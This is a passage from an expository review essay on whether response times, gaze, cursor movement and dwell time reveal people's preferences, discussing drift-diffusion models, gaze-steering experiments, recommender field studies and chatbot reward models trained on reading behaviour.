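The test from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also fails here. When the shopper values both equally, the head start puts the chocolate in the lead at every deadline, so the test indicates a preference for chocolate. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes that speed depends only on value, which isn't true when there is a head start. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that impulsive tendencies complicate the link between speed and correct choices. The weighting by Echenique and colleagues could make this error worse, because it gives the most influence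 to the fastest choices, which a head start is most likely to have produced.

An analyst who knew the starting point could correct for it by subtracting it from the average choice before dividing. In the case of equal values, this gives (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.75 = 0, which is right. A log of choices does not record the starting point, but it may contain indirect evidence of it. In the same case, the shopper takes 0.58 units on average to choose the chocolate and 1.25 to choose the apple, whereas without a head start both would take equally long. However, the same gap can arise without a head start, because in many experiments where one answer is correct, people make their mistakes more slowly than their correct choices. Choosing the apple more slowly than the chocolate could therefore mean that the shopper is tempted, or that they prefer chocolate and occasionally pick the apple by mistake.

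Experiments differ on how common such head starts are. *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness and Tastiness Are Processed* (Sullivan, Hutcherson, Harris and Rangel, 2015) tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between foods. On average, taste began to influence the mouse's path about a fifth of a second before health did. People whose movements reflected health relatively early showed more self-control. This lead would work much like a head start for the tastier food, and a hurried choice would leave less time for health to affect the decision.

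However, Krajbich, Bartling, Hare and Fehr (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, reanalysed experiments in which one type of choice had seemed more intuitive because people made it faster. Once they accounted for how close the options were in value, neither type was systematically faster. They could also make selfish choices faster or slower than generous ones by changing the options.

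Time pressure tests this more directly. A hurried person settles for less evidence, which brings the boundaries closer and makes a head start matter more. If the shopper's boundaries move in to 0.75 on either side and the tally still starts at 0.5, the shopper picks chocolate 83% of the time instead of 75%. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay in social decision making*, looked for this effect in choices about dividing money with a stranger. Time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, and a forced delay had the opposite effect on both.

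Their result supports the idea of a head start, but its direction differed from person to person. Dividing money differs somewhat from resisting chocolate, but if temptation works similarly, someone who has bought an apple every day for years may have a head start towards the apple. A rule that dismissed every fast choice as an impulse would then miss some of that person's firmest preferences.

This matters for the choices between money now and money later in the test by Echenique and colleagues. People who take the smaller reward today may be showing present bias, giving extra weight to the immediate reward against their own earlier plan. If the immediate reward also has a head start, they will take it quickly, and the method will treat that speed as evidence of a strong preference.

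### Other reasons for a pause

Slow choices are no easier to interpret. In the model, a slow choice means the options are nearly equal in value, but people pause for other reasons too.

A long answer takes longer to read than a short one, whatever the reader thinks of it. For pictures, researchers often treat the time needed to take in the options as a constant, and Li and colleagues found that ignoring such a constant barely affected their results. With text, reading time varies between pairs, so a model trained on raw response times could learn that people are indifferent to long answers.

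People may pause because they can't tell what an option is, even when they know what they want. For example, a shopper who is quite sure what size of table they want may pause over a product page because it gives no measurements.

**Inner conflict.** Someone choosing between two similar yoghurts and someone on a diet looking at a cake may both have a drift near zero. The first person hardly cares, while the second cares a great deal about two things that conflict. The model has only one number for the difference in value, so it can't distinguish these cases. The two people would probably react very differently to a feed that offered more of the same.

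A distraction such as a phone call can add minutes to a response time, and those minutes have nothing to do with the options. Li and colleagues name crowdworkers' wandering attention as a limit of their method and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable responses. Setting a cutoff for very long times helps with the worst cases, but response time alone can't distinguish a three-second glance at a message from three seconds of thought.

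### Hesitation and tolerance in recommenders

Few studies outside the laboratory have asked people directly about hesitation. One that did is *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It defines hesitation as uncertainty that takes extra effort to resolve before a person knows whether something interests them. Hesitation may be followed by what the paper calls tolerance, in which the person carries on with an item for a while despite realising that they don't want it. A recommender that counts clicks would record tolerance as a success.

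Their two surveys received 5,556 valid responses out of 6,644 and 2,879 out of 3,864. In the first, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation. Asked why, 64% blamed information that was insufficient or of doubtful quality, and 67% said they questioned whether something was authentic when they saw it was an advertisement. Hesitation here has more to do with confusion and mistrust than with two evenly matched options. In the second survey, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed after spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The percentages are best read as rough, because the respondents came mainly from a Chinese community for software developers and several of the yes-or-no questions were leading.

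Zou and colleagues then looked for tolerance in logs from Taobao, a shopping platform, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. The logs don't record pauses before a choice, so this part of the study doesn't measure hesitation as response time. On Taobao they counted clicks on items that the user then didn't buy, save or add to the basket. On Kuaishou they counted videos of which a user watched a smaller share than that user's average. People with more of these clicks or views in one week were more likely to be less active the next.

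This finding may be unreliable for two reasons. Any viewer will watch many videos for less than their own average time, including some they enjoyed. On Taobao, tolerance and activity were both click counts, so someone who had an unusually busy week would score high on tolerance and then appear to lose interest when their clicking returned to normal.

The field study is stronger evidence because it changed the system. On a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users, the ranking model had treated every click as a sign of interest. Zou and colleagues changed this for four groups of 80,000 users, each for a week in 2024. For two groups, they counted a click as a sign of disinterest if the user then watched for less time than their average. For the other two, they counted such a click as a weak sign of interest, and gave it less weight the further the viewing time fell below the average.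 They compared each group with users who had the old system.

| Treatment of short views | Change in next-day return | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterest, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Disinterest, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily changes in return ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so the average for any one group could easily be due to chance. The direction of the changes is more persuasive, since return rose on 21 of the 28 days across the four groups. Time on the platform fell in three of the four groups, which Zou and colleagues interpret as the removal of minutes that people had spent without getting much from them. They did not ask these users whether they were more satisfied, and they note that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

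## Gaze and cursor movement: attention as a sign of value

Response time can show that someone hesitated, but not which option they were examining. Gaze provides some of that information. If a shopper looks at one table for three seconds and another for half a second, a camera can record the difference even if the shopper buys neither. Without a camera, companies can use cursor movement as a proxy for gaze.

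### What the instruments record

When people look at a page, their eyes stop for a fraction of a second, jump, and stop again. An eye tracker estimates where on the screen each stop, or fixation, falls and how long it lasts. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) asked 47 people to examine Google results pages as if they were about to buy something, while a tracker took 150 readings a second. On average, participants spent 22 seconds on a page and made 84 fixations of about a fifth of a second each. The researchers measured attention to an advertisement as its share of the total fixation time.

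A webcam is cheaper than a dedicated eye tracker but less accurate. Chang and colleagues used WebGazer, a program that learns during a short calibration how a person's webcam image corresponds to points on the screen. They required a calibration accuracy of at least 70% and used large text and wide line spacing so that small errors mattered less.

A cursor log records the cursor's position at each moment, any scroll or click, and the part of the page involved. Any website can collect one without a camera from visitors who use a mouse, but not from people on phones.

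The cursor is often far from where a person is looking. In the data from Latifzadeh and colleagues, the average distance was 373 pixels on a 1,280 × 1,024 pixel screen, about twice the 178 pixels that Jeff Huang and others had measured in earlier work on web search. The gap was larger vertically than horizontally, so on a results page the cursor can easily rest on one result while the person reads another. The chatbot study found that cursor and gaze positions match better when a long text forces the reader to scroll.

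### Looking as part of choosing

The drift-diffusion model does not include where people look. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) added gaze to the model. Hungry participants rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then chose between two at a time while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had given both the same rating.

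The attentional drift-diffusion model explains this by scaling down the value of whichever option the person is not looking at. Let r_L and r_R be the ratings of the left and right snacks. At each small step in time, the tally of evidence changes by

d · (r_L − θ · r_R) + noise, while the person looks left,

d · (θ · r_L − r_R) + noise, while the person looks right.

The number d sets the speed, and θ is the share of its value that a snack keeps while the person is looking at the other one. If θ were 1, gaze would make no difference. Krajbich and his co-authors found that a θ of 0.3 fitted their data best.

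Suppose a chocolate bar on the left has a rating of 5 and a bag of pretzels on the right has a rating of 4. While the person looks at the chocolate, the difference is 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 in its favour. While they look at the pretzels, it is 0.3 × 5 − 4 = −2.5, which favours the pretzels. The outcome therefore depends on how the person divides their time. With the settings from the original study, the chance of choosing the chocolate is roughly 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x is the average of these two differences, weighted by looking time. (This treats the back-and-forth as a steady drift, so the percentages are approximate.)

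| Share of time on the chocolate | Average difference, x | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.61 | 35% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 66% |
| 70% | 1.91 | 87% |

The person likes the chocolate slightly more in all three rows. An analyst who saw only the choices would infer a firm preference for chocolate from the last row and a preference for pretzels from the first. An analyst who also had the gaze data could correct for this. But if the model is right, anything that draws the eyes, such as a larger picture or a central position, also influences the choice. A platform that controls the layout will therefore mistake its own influence for the person's preference.

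In the model, looking at an option for longer makes it more attractive if the person likes it and less attractive if they dislike it. For example, if both options have a rating of −5, looking at the left one changes the difference to −5 + 1.5 = −3.5, which pushes the person away from it. The snack experiments left out items with negative ratings, so they provide little evidence about how people look at things they dislike.

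### Steering the eyes

People may look longer at what they already like. To find out whether looking at something also makes people more likely to choose it, researchers have to control where people look.

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, asked people which of two faces was more attractive. Participants at first divided their gaze evenly, then shifted it towards the face they were about to choose. When the faces were about equally attractive, the likelihood that participants were looking at their eventual choice reached 83%. The researchers called this the gaze cascade and proposed a loop in which people look longer at what they like, which makes them like it more.

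To test the second half of the loop, they showed two closely matched faces in turn on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. After six rounds, participants chose the longer-shown face 59% of the time. Two rounds had no clear effect. The longer showing also didn't help when participants kept their eyes still, or when they were asked which face was rounder. The groups had only 10 to 15 people each, but the main result has held up. *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time* reports 57% for preference and again no effect on judgments of roundness.

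*A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) pooled experiments of this kind, all with two options, so chance was 50%. Controlling total viewing time raised choices of the favoured option to 54.1%, and controlling the last fixation raised them to 53.2%. Controlling the first fixation had no clear effect, at 50.7%. The meta-analysis found slight publication bias, so the true effects are probably a little smaller.

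A shift of three or four choices in a hundred would be hard for any one person to notice, but it could be worth a lot to a company that presents millions of choices. Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020) suggested in an earlier conference paper with the same title that marketers could exploit this effect by showing a product more often while someone is deciding, or by triggering the choice at a critical moment.

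Le Pelley and Newell (2026) tested a version of the second technique in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*. Their participants chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. On the critical trials, the software picked one option as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target's side for at least 0.75 seconds and the other side for at least 0.25 seconds, both options vanished and a prompt to choose appeared. After each choice, the software lowered the value of the chosen option and raised the value of the other, gradually approaching amounts that the participant valued equally.

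Participants treated 100 certain points as equal to a 50% chance of 283 when the safe option was the target, and to a 50% chance of 266 when the risky option was. The effect was small but appeared in both experiments, which had a total of 208 participants after exclusions. The prompt tended to arrive while participants were looking at the target, but they did not look at it for longer overall. This counts against the loop proposed by Shimojo and colleagues, which depends on longer looking. The result could fit the attentional model if people keep gathering evidence for the option they saw last, even after it has disappeared.

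### Eyes that follow the decision

These experiments show that looking can influence choosing, but several findings suggest that this influence does not explain most of the link between the two in ordinary viewing.

One problem is that people look at whatever their task requires. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* compared people picking the item they liked with people picking the one they disliked. The second group looked more at the disliked item. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* cites similar results, along with failed attempts to confirm that the gaze cascade is specific to preference, and concludes that the cascade reflects visual decision-making in general. A reader searching for the worst answer in a list would produce the same gaze record as one who had found a favourite.

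Another problem is timing. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) reanalysed six studies of food choice, including the original one, and tested two predictions of the attentional model that Krajbich helped create.

The equation's first prediction is that the last look should be more closely tied to the choice when both snacks are good. Moving the eyes from the right snack to the left one changes the difference by (1 − θ)(r_L + r_R), which is 6.3 for snacks rated 5 and 4 but only 2.1 for snacks rated 2 and 1. In the four datasets that allowed the test, the link was no stronger when both snacks were good, and in some it was weaker.

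The model's second prediction is that people who choose the snack they had rated lower will have looked at it for unusually long, because in the model, looking at a snack longer makes people more likely to choose it. In the data, people looked longer at the snack they chose by about the same margin whether or not the choice agreed with their ratings.

Zylberberg and colleagues propose that people often decide first, then look at the chosen snack while their finger is still moving toward the key. They built a model in which gaze does not influence the choice, and it still produced a gaze cascade and a tendency to choose the last item viewed. As the model predicts, participants were even more likely to be looking at the chosen snack just after the key press than just before it.

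Their model does not fit all the data. The longer people looked at the first snack, the more likely they were to choose it, even when they then looked at the other one, which suggests that gaze and preference are also linked before the decision. A hybrid of the two models did not fit all the data either. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects processes both during and after the decision.

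This would help explain why directing people's gaze has such small effects. For two snacks rated 5, the rough formula above implies that someone who spent 75% of the time looking at one would choose it 85% of the time. In the face experiment, which imposed the same 75–25 split, people chose the face they looked at longer 59% of the time. The comparison is loose because faces and snacks are different kinds of choices, but a gap in this direction is what we would expect if some of the looks that the original model treated as causes of decisions actually followed them.

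A company may learn little from where people look just before they click that it couldn't learn from the click itself. Earlier looks provide more new information, but layout also influences them more.

### Cues that no longer pay

The eyes also go to things that used to be rewarding. In *Value-driven attentional capture* (2011), Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis first paid participants to find a red or green circle, with one colour usually earning more than the other. In a second phase, participants had to find the shape that differed from the rest, and colour no longer mattered or earned anything. They were still slower when one of the other shapes had the colour that had paid well.

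Their responses slowed even though looking for that colour no longer served any purpose. By analogy, if an app's red badge used to mean a message from a friend, it may keep attracting the eye after the company starts using it for promotions. A system that treats the glance as interest in the promotion would be recording a response to what the badge used to mean. Researchers report that drug cues attract the attention of people with addictions in a related way.

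A valuable option can also distract people when they can't have it. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* describes experiments in which participants chose between two options while a third, unavailable option was on the screen. The more valuable the third option was, the more slowly they chose between the other two, and the more often they picked the unavailable one by mistake. The option that drew their attention was valuable, but attending to it made their decisions worse.

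### Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer

In June 2026, Chang and colleagues released IFLLM, a dataset that pairs gaze and cursor movements with people's stated preferences between chatbot answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, picked topics they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions on each. In 695 tasks, they saw two answers from different language models side by side and said which they preferred. In another 641, they saw one answer at a time. The website recorded gaze and cursor positions about ten times a second.

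The number of workers is unclear. The paper's summary says that 59 workers did 1,336 tasks, while the main text gives 83 workers for the same number of tasks. The main text then says that quality checks removed 24 workers and 9.4% of the tasks. The 59 is evidently 83 minus 24, but the number of tasks should have fallen too. Either the 1,336 tasks include work that the checks rejected, or the main text gives the wrong number of workers for them. 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the results depend heavily on a small group.

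Chang and colleagues trained reward models to predict which of the two answers a worker would prefer. Some models used only the text, while others also used behaviour, such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. The most accurate model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees.

| Information used | Type of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
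| Text only | Language model (ModernBERT) | 55.5% |
| Text, gaze and mouse | Language model (ModernBERT) | 59.0% |
| All text-length, gaze and mouse features | Random forest | 60.7% |
| Selected features, without the mouse | Random forest | 60.9% |
| Selected features, without gaze | Random forest | 62.7% |
| Selected features, with gaze and mouse | Random forest | 64.2% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model, reached only 53% from the text. Behavioural data clearly helped, but the reported rise from about 55% to 64% probably overstates how much. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features by training on all the data, including the preferences they later used for testing. Without that selection, the forest reached 60.7%. The comparison also changes both the type of model and the information it receives. When ModernBERT received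 the same behavioural features, its accuracy rose by about 3.5 points.

Removing the mouse data hurt the random forest's predictions more than removing the gaze data, partly because readers have to scroll through long answers, which leaves a record of how far they got. For short answers, which they can read without touching the mouse, the forest relied much more on gaze. Workers tended to spend longer on the answers they preferred and to read further into them, though reading further made little difference at either extreme.

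These patterns also depended on the page. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, so equal reading times would not mean equal interest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but spent much of their time near the top of long ones. Workers also differed from one another, with some reading steadily to the end and others hardly reading at all.

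### From prediction to training

Chang and colleagues next used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, with a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, then scored answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the models' average score by 0.12 points, while predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze had improved the predictions, but it cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the forest had picked up noise from the webcams.

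Training on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. This weak result may reflect differences in training rather than mouse movements being a more accurate sign of what the workers preferred. Each preference predicted from mouse movements came with a confidence level, so training could concentrate on the clearest cases. The stated preferences had no confidence levels, and the training method was slightly different. Chang and colleagues attribute the result to the missing confidence levels.

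A small check with human judges, using 30 questions and one of the eight models, also favoured behaviour over text alone. But it tested the version with both gaze and mouse, not the mouse-only version that had done best. Using any version at scale would also require people to read new answers in each round of training, because the reward model can't score an answer without a record of someone reading it.

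The study tests whether behaviour predicts a preference that the worker states moments later, not whether the worker would endorse that preference on reflection. Someone might read a flattering or alarming answer to the end, say they prefer it, and later wish they had chosen the plainer one. Workers also rated how much they knew about each topic before and after the conversation. Those ratings may provide a little evidence closer to that question, but Chang and colleagues have not yet analysed them.

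### Predicted gaze and simulated users

Earlier work added gaze to reward models without recording readers. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (2025), Angela Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used another model to predict, from the text alone, where a reader would look. They reported better predictions on standard datasets of human preferences. Predicted gaze describes how people typically read a passage, which may help a model find the important words, but it can't show that a particular reader lost interest halfway through. The same group also used laboratory eye trackers to record people reading chatbot answers. The resulting dataset, OASST-ETC, doesn't include mouse movements.

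Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Through Their Eyes*, used real gaze data to build simulated users, which can stand in for people when a company tests a recommender. They recorded 83 people choosing films from a grid of 15 posters. In more than 90% of 575 sessions, the film that a person clicked was among the two they had looked at longest. Two posters picked at random would include the clicked one only 13% of the time. But people usually look at a poster while they move the cursor to it and click, so some of the looking time probably came after the decision.

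Huang and colleagues trained an image-processing model to predict each person's clicks and to attend to the parts of the screen where that person had looked. They tested it on 76 held-out sessions. In the best case, its accuracy doubled from 10.5% to 21.1%, or from 8 correct clicks to 16. When they left out the gaze part of the training, accuracy fell to 9.2%, so the improvement depended on gaze.

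The simulated users still got nearly four clicks in five wrong, even though real people's gaze had narrowed the choice to two posters in most sessions. The simulator has to predict where a person will look on a new screen, while the 90% figure comes from recording where people actually looked. The simulator also learns to attend to whatever drew people's eyes, regardless of why. A company that tested a recommender on such users might favour posters that attract attention over films that people would be glad to have watched.

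## Whether a signal people cannot control is more truthful

People rarely plan how long they pause or where they look, and many designers therefore trust such signals over what people say. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) describes fieldwork between 2011 and 2016 with American developers of music recommenders, who often spoke of "hooking" their users. Seaver observes that designers of recommenders take behavioural signals "as more truthful than users' explicit ratings" (quoted in Brown), and traces this habit to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour without reference to the mind.

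The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. People misreport what they want.
2. Misreporting requires control over the signal.
3. People do not control their micro-behaviours.
4. So micro-behaviours report people's wants more truthfully than people do.

The first three claims are each partly true, but the fourth would not follow even if they were entirely true, because a signal can be free of deceit and still have nothing to do with what a person wants. The argument also needs the premise that any signal people cannot control reflects a preference.

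### What people say they want

The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from Netflix. In a 2013 interview with Wired, which Downes.ca reproduces, Carlos Gomez-Uribe of Netflix said that people may not want to watch a film like *Schindler's List* after work on a Wednesday, even though they rate it above silly comedies. Many subscribers also told Netflix that they often watched foreign films and documentaries, but they seldom did. Gomez-Uribe's colleague Xavier Amatriain called many ratings "aspirational". Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, a former Google scientist quoted in CinemaBlend's *How Netflix Knows Its Subscribers Better Than We Know Ourselves*, makes the same point about queues, which people fill with highbrow films that they plan to watch in a few days.

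Only the claim about watching documentaries is clearly a misreport. Someone who gives *Schindler's List* five stars is probably answering honestly about how good the film is, which is a different question from whether they want to see it tonight. Someone who queues highbrow films may sincerely plan to watch them, then feel too tired. What subscribers watch proves these ratings and queues wrong only if revealed preference holds, meaning that people's choices show what they want.

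The second claim holds for lies but not for mistakes. In *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023) found that users of a music discovery app rated so differently from one another that estimates of an item's quality reflected who had rated it more than the item itself. These users may not have been hiding anything. Involuntary signals also contain unintentional errors, such as the effects of layout and text length.

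### Steering the signal

The third claim can be tested experimentally. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to shape what an algorithm will show them later, which they call strategization. In one of their examples, a person enjoys a cat video but stops it early for fear of being shown only cat videos. Because the person controls the dwell time, it understates their enjoyment.

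The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, who used a custom-built music player in two five-minute sessions. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to dwell time, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

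Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that dwell time mattered. The dwell-time group also used them less than people who were told nothing, although its instructions did not mention likes. Cen and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were not simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

The results for dwell time are less clear. People who expected recommendations spent less time on each song, about 18% less if the paper's logarithms are natural ones, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also gave more likes and dislikes, so they may have been hurrying to rate more songs, not trying to signal their tastes through listening time. Even so, a short listen from them did not mean the same thing as a short listen from someone listening for pleasure.

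Telling people that dwell time counted did not change how long they listened on average. It seemed to make their listening times more varied, as would happen if they stayed longer on songs they wanted more of and left the others sooner. But this effect was only suggestive (p = 0.06) and not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people steer their likes, but weaker evidence that they deliberately steer their dwell time.

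Some participants said they do both outside the laboratory. One clicks away quickly from uninteresting things because "I do not want to linger too long". Another leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get more of a genre, and a third leaves the room while YouTube plays. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts. The researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and it labeled about 47% as describing strategizing, but its counts varied a good deal across ten attempts.

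People can control some signals more easily than others. Leaving a video early is easier than keeping their eyes off a bright thumbnail, though nobody in this study tried to control their gaze. People also have no reason to disguise a pause until they learn that software is timing it, so a signal may become less reliable as more people learn that it is being used.

### What escapes control

Some behaviour is outside people's control but doesn't reflect what they want. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) open a paper on habits and goals with a professor who, perhaps while thinking about research, walks to the door he has used for years, even though he knows it is closed for renovation. Someone who saw only a record of his steps might wrongly conclude that he wanted to use that door.

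People can acquire an automatic response within minutes, so it does not have to come from deep within them. According to *Powerful Instructions*, a review of experiments, a task can become automatic as soon as someone has received the instructions for it, before any practice.

Psychologists have already tried to get past what people say by measuring responses that are hard to control. The most popular of these implicit measures is the Implicit Association Test. In a simple version, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one block, flowers share a key with positive words and insects with negative ones, and another block reverses the pairings. Most people are faster in the first block, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of how much more they like flowers than insects. They hoped such tests would explain why people who say they believe in equality still discriminate,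 or why smokers who know the risks keep smoking.

*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) reviewed two decades of results and found them disappointing. Two meta-analyses put the average correlation between scores on implicit tests and behaviour at 0.27 and 0.14, so the scores accounted for about 7% and 2% of the differences in behaviour. A third estimated a range of −0.14 to 0.32 for the correlations in most settings. Adding implicit measures to self-reports explained only another 1 to 5% of the differences. Self-reports were not good predictors either, but one analysis put their average correlation with behaviour at 0.38.

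Meissner and colleagues offer four explanations for these results. First, the test measures more than attitudes. People can simplify the easier block by sorting every item as good or bad and ignoring whether it is a flower or an insect, and how much this helps them depends partly on skills such as switching between tasks. Second, the test measures liking, while behaviour may depend more often on wanting. Third, it measures associations rather than beliefs. A smoker may associate cigarettes with both relief and cancer, and neither association determines what the smoker will do. Fourth, the tests usually leave out context, which strongly affects behaviour. A person's general attitude to chocolate is weak evidence of whether they will buy it at a particular till.

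Dwell time will predict the behaviour a platform cares about better than implicit tests do, because it is part of that behaviour. But the history of implicit tests gives little support to the idea that a response is a better guide to what people want because they can't control it. The tests were hard to fake, yet they added little to what people said when asked directly.

### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

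If involuntary behaviour were more truthful, an algorithm should learn people's preferences better from their quick choices than from their careful ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue the opposite. They looked at prejudice, which psychologists have often found to be stronger in snap decisions. In their model, the chance that a user clicks on a post is

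Pr(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u · (1 − b · g)))

where u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if it comes from someone outside the user's own group and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when the user is choosing fast. Suppose that u = 1. The user clicks on a post from their own group 73% of the time. If b is 0.2 for careful choices and 0.5 for hurried ones, the user clicks on an equally valued post from an outsider 69% of the time when careful and 62% when hurried. An algorithm that sees only the hurried clicks will infer a preference that the user does not have. (The formula makes sense only for posts that the user values. If u is negative, the bias makes clicks on outsiders' posts more likely.)

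To test this, the researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a review and a reviewer's name, which suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name contained no information about the film. Some participants were rushed. They had five minutes, were told that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a slow clock.

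Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its reviewer was from their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unrushed participants. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices and tested both on the same held-out people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films from own-group reviewers 2.7 places higher than other films, compared with about 1 place higher for the one trained on unrushed choices.

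In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the gap in choices was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for unrushed ones. Neither gap was statistically significant, and the theory predicts a larger gap for rushed participants. The algorithms still favoured own-group reviewers, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that algorithms average over many similar choices, which makes a faint bias easier to detect, and that ranking turns small differences in predicted clicks into whole places. But ranking can magnify noise in the same way, so this experiment supports the theory less strongly than the first.

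Even the first experiment may have been too small to compare the two conditions reliably. Agan (2025) registered a larger trial, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, with two new experiments of 1,600 people each. Agan estimates that these could detect a difference of 2.1 points between conditions, larger than the 1.7 points found in the first experiment. The registration, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

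The researchers also audited Facebook, whose users report putting less thought into scrolling through posts than into adding friends. They had 662 American users share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Posts by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by friends of other races. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. They did not find a clear gap in either country in People You May Know, the list of suggested friends.

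This fits the theory, but the two lists differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the researchers asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to add them. The researchers also could not observe dwell time, but for a smaller group of 104 users they recorded the last ten posts each user had reacted to or commented on. About 60% of these posts were from the user's own group, compared with 45% of the ten posts that users said they most wanted to see.

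Agan and colleagues accept that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain, and they treat the deliberate choice as the preference partly for convenience. The hurried choices may therefore have exposed a real prejudice that the careful ones concealed, as a defender of involuntary signals could argue. But the participants were choosing films, so an algorithm would still produce a wrong inference if it treated a dislike of certain people as a dislike of certain films.

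*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) suggests why such misunderstandings may persist. Fast reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A company that judges its signals by how well they predict behaviour will therefore tend to favour those that capture fast reactions. The argument is theoretical, but it would explain how a signal can look truthful to an engineer simply because it is predictable.

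### An interest that a person disowns

The case for involuntary signals is stronger when shame or ignorance hides what someone wants. A man who grew up hearing that knitting is for women might stop at every knitting video, then press "not interested" in case somebody sees his feed. In a survey, he would say he had no interest in knitting, and he might believe it. Knitting would do him no harm and he would probably enjoy it, so his lingering is better evidence than his answer. A system that always put stated wishes first would reinforce the prejudice he grew up with.

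Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Her story shows that a record of behaviour can draw attention to something a person has not yet put into words. It doesn't show that involuntary signals in particular were responsible, since both services also learn from what people choose to play.

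A feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives, but she sees the posts because she lives in a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown argues that people can reasonably use a feed to raise questions about themselves if they don't simply accept what it suggests, and that they could do this better if they could see why posts were recommended.

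The knitter and someone with an eating disorder who dreads seeing more dieting videos both linger and both press "not interested", so pauses alone can't distinguish them. A system could offer the knitter a few videos privately, tell him why, and make them easy to refuse. If he keeps refusing when he has nobody to hide from, his refusal should count for more than his pauses. The same trial could harm the person with the eating disorder, so the possible harm of being wrong matters as well as the strength of the signal.

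### Signals that people do not choose to send

A person who presses "like" knows they are telling the platform something, but someone who pauses usually isn't trying to, and can hardly agree in advance to reveal an interest they don't know they have. People's lack of control over the signal is supposed to make it trustworthy, but it also makes the signal hard to withhold. Brown cites a leaked Facebook strategy document which claimed the company could work out from young people's online activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". A general agreement to data collection is poor evidence that they consented to having their feelings inferred.

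The European Union's AI Act restricts only part of this. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems can be legal, but since August 2026 organisations that use them have generally had to inform the people exposed to them. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This definition would cover a shop that uses a webcam to judge whether customers look sad, but probably not a feed that infers an interest in knitting from ordinary dwell time.

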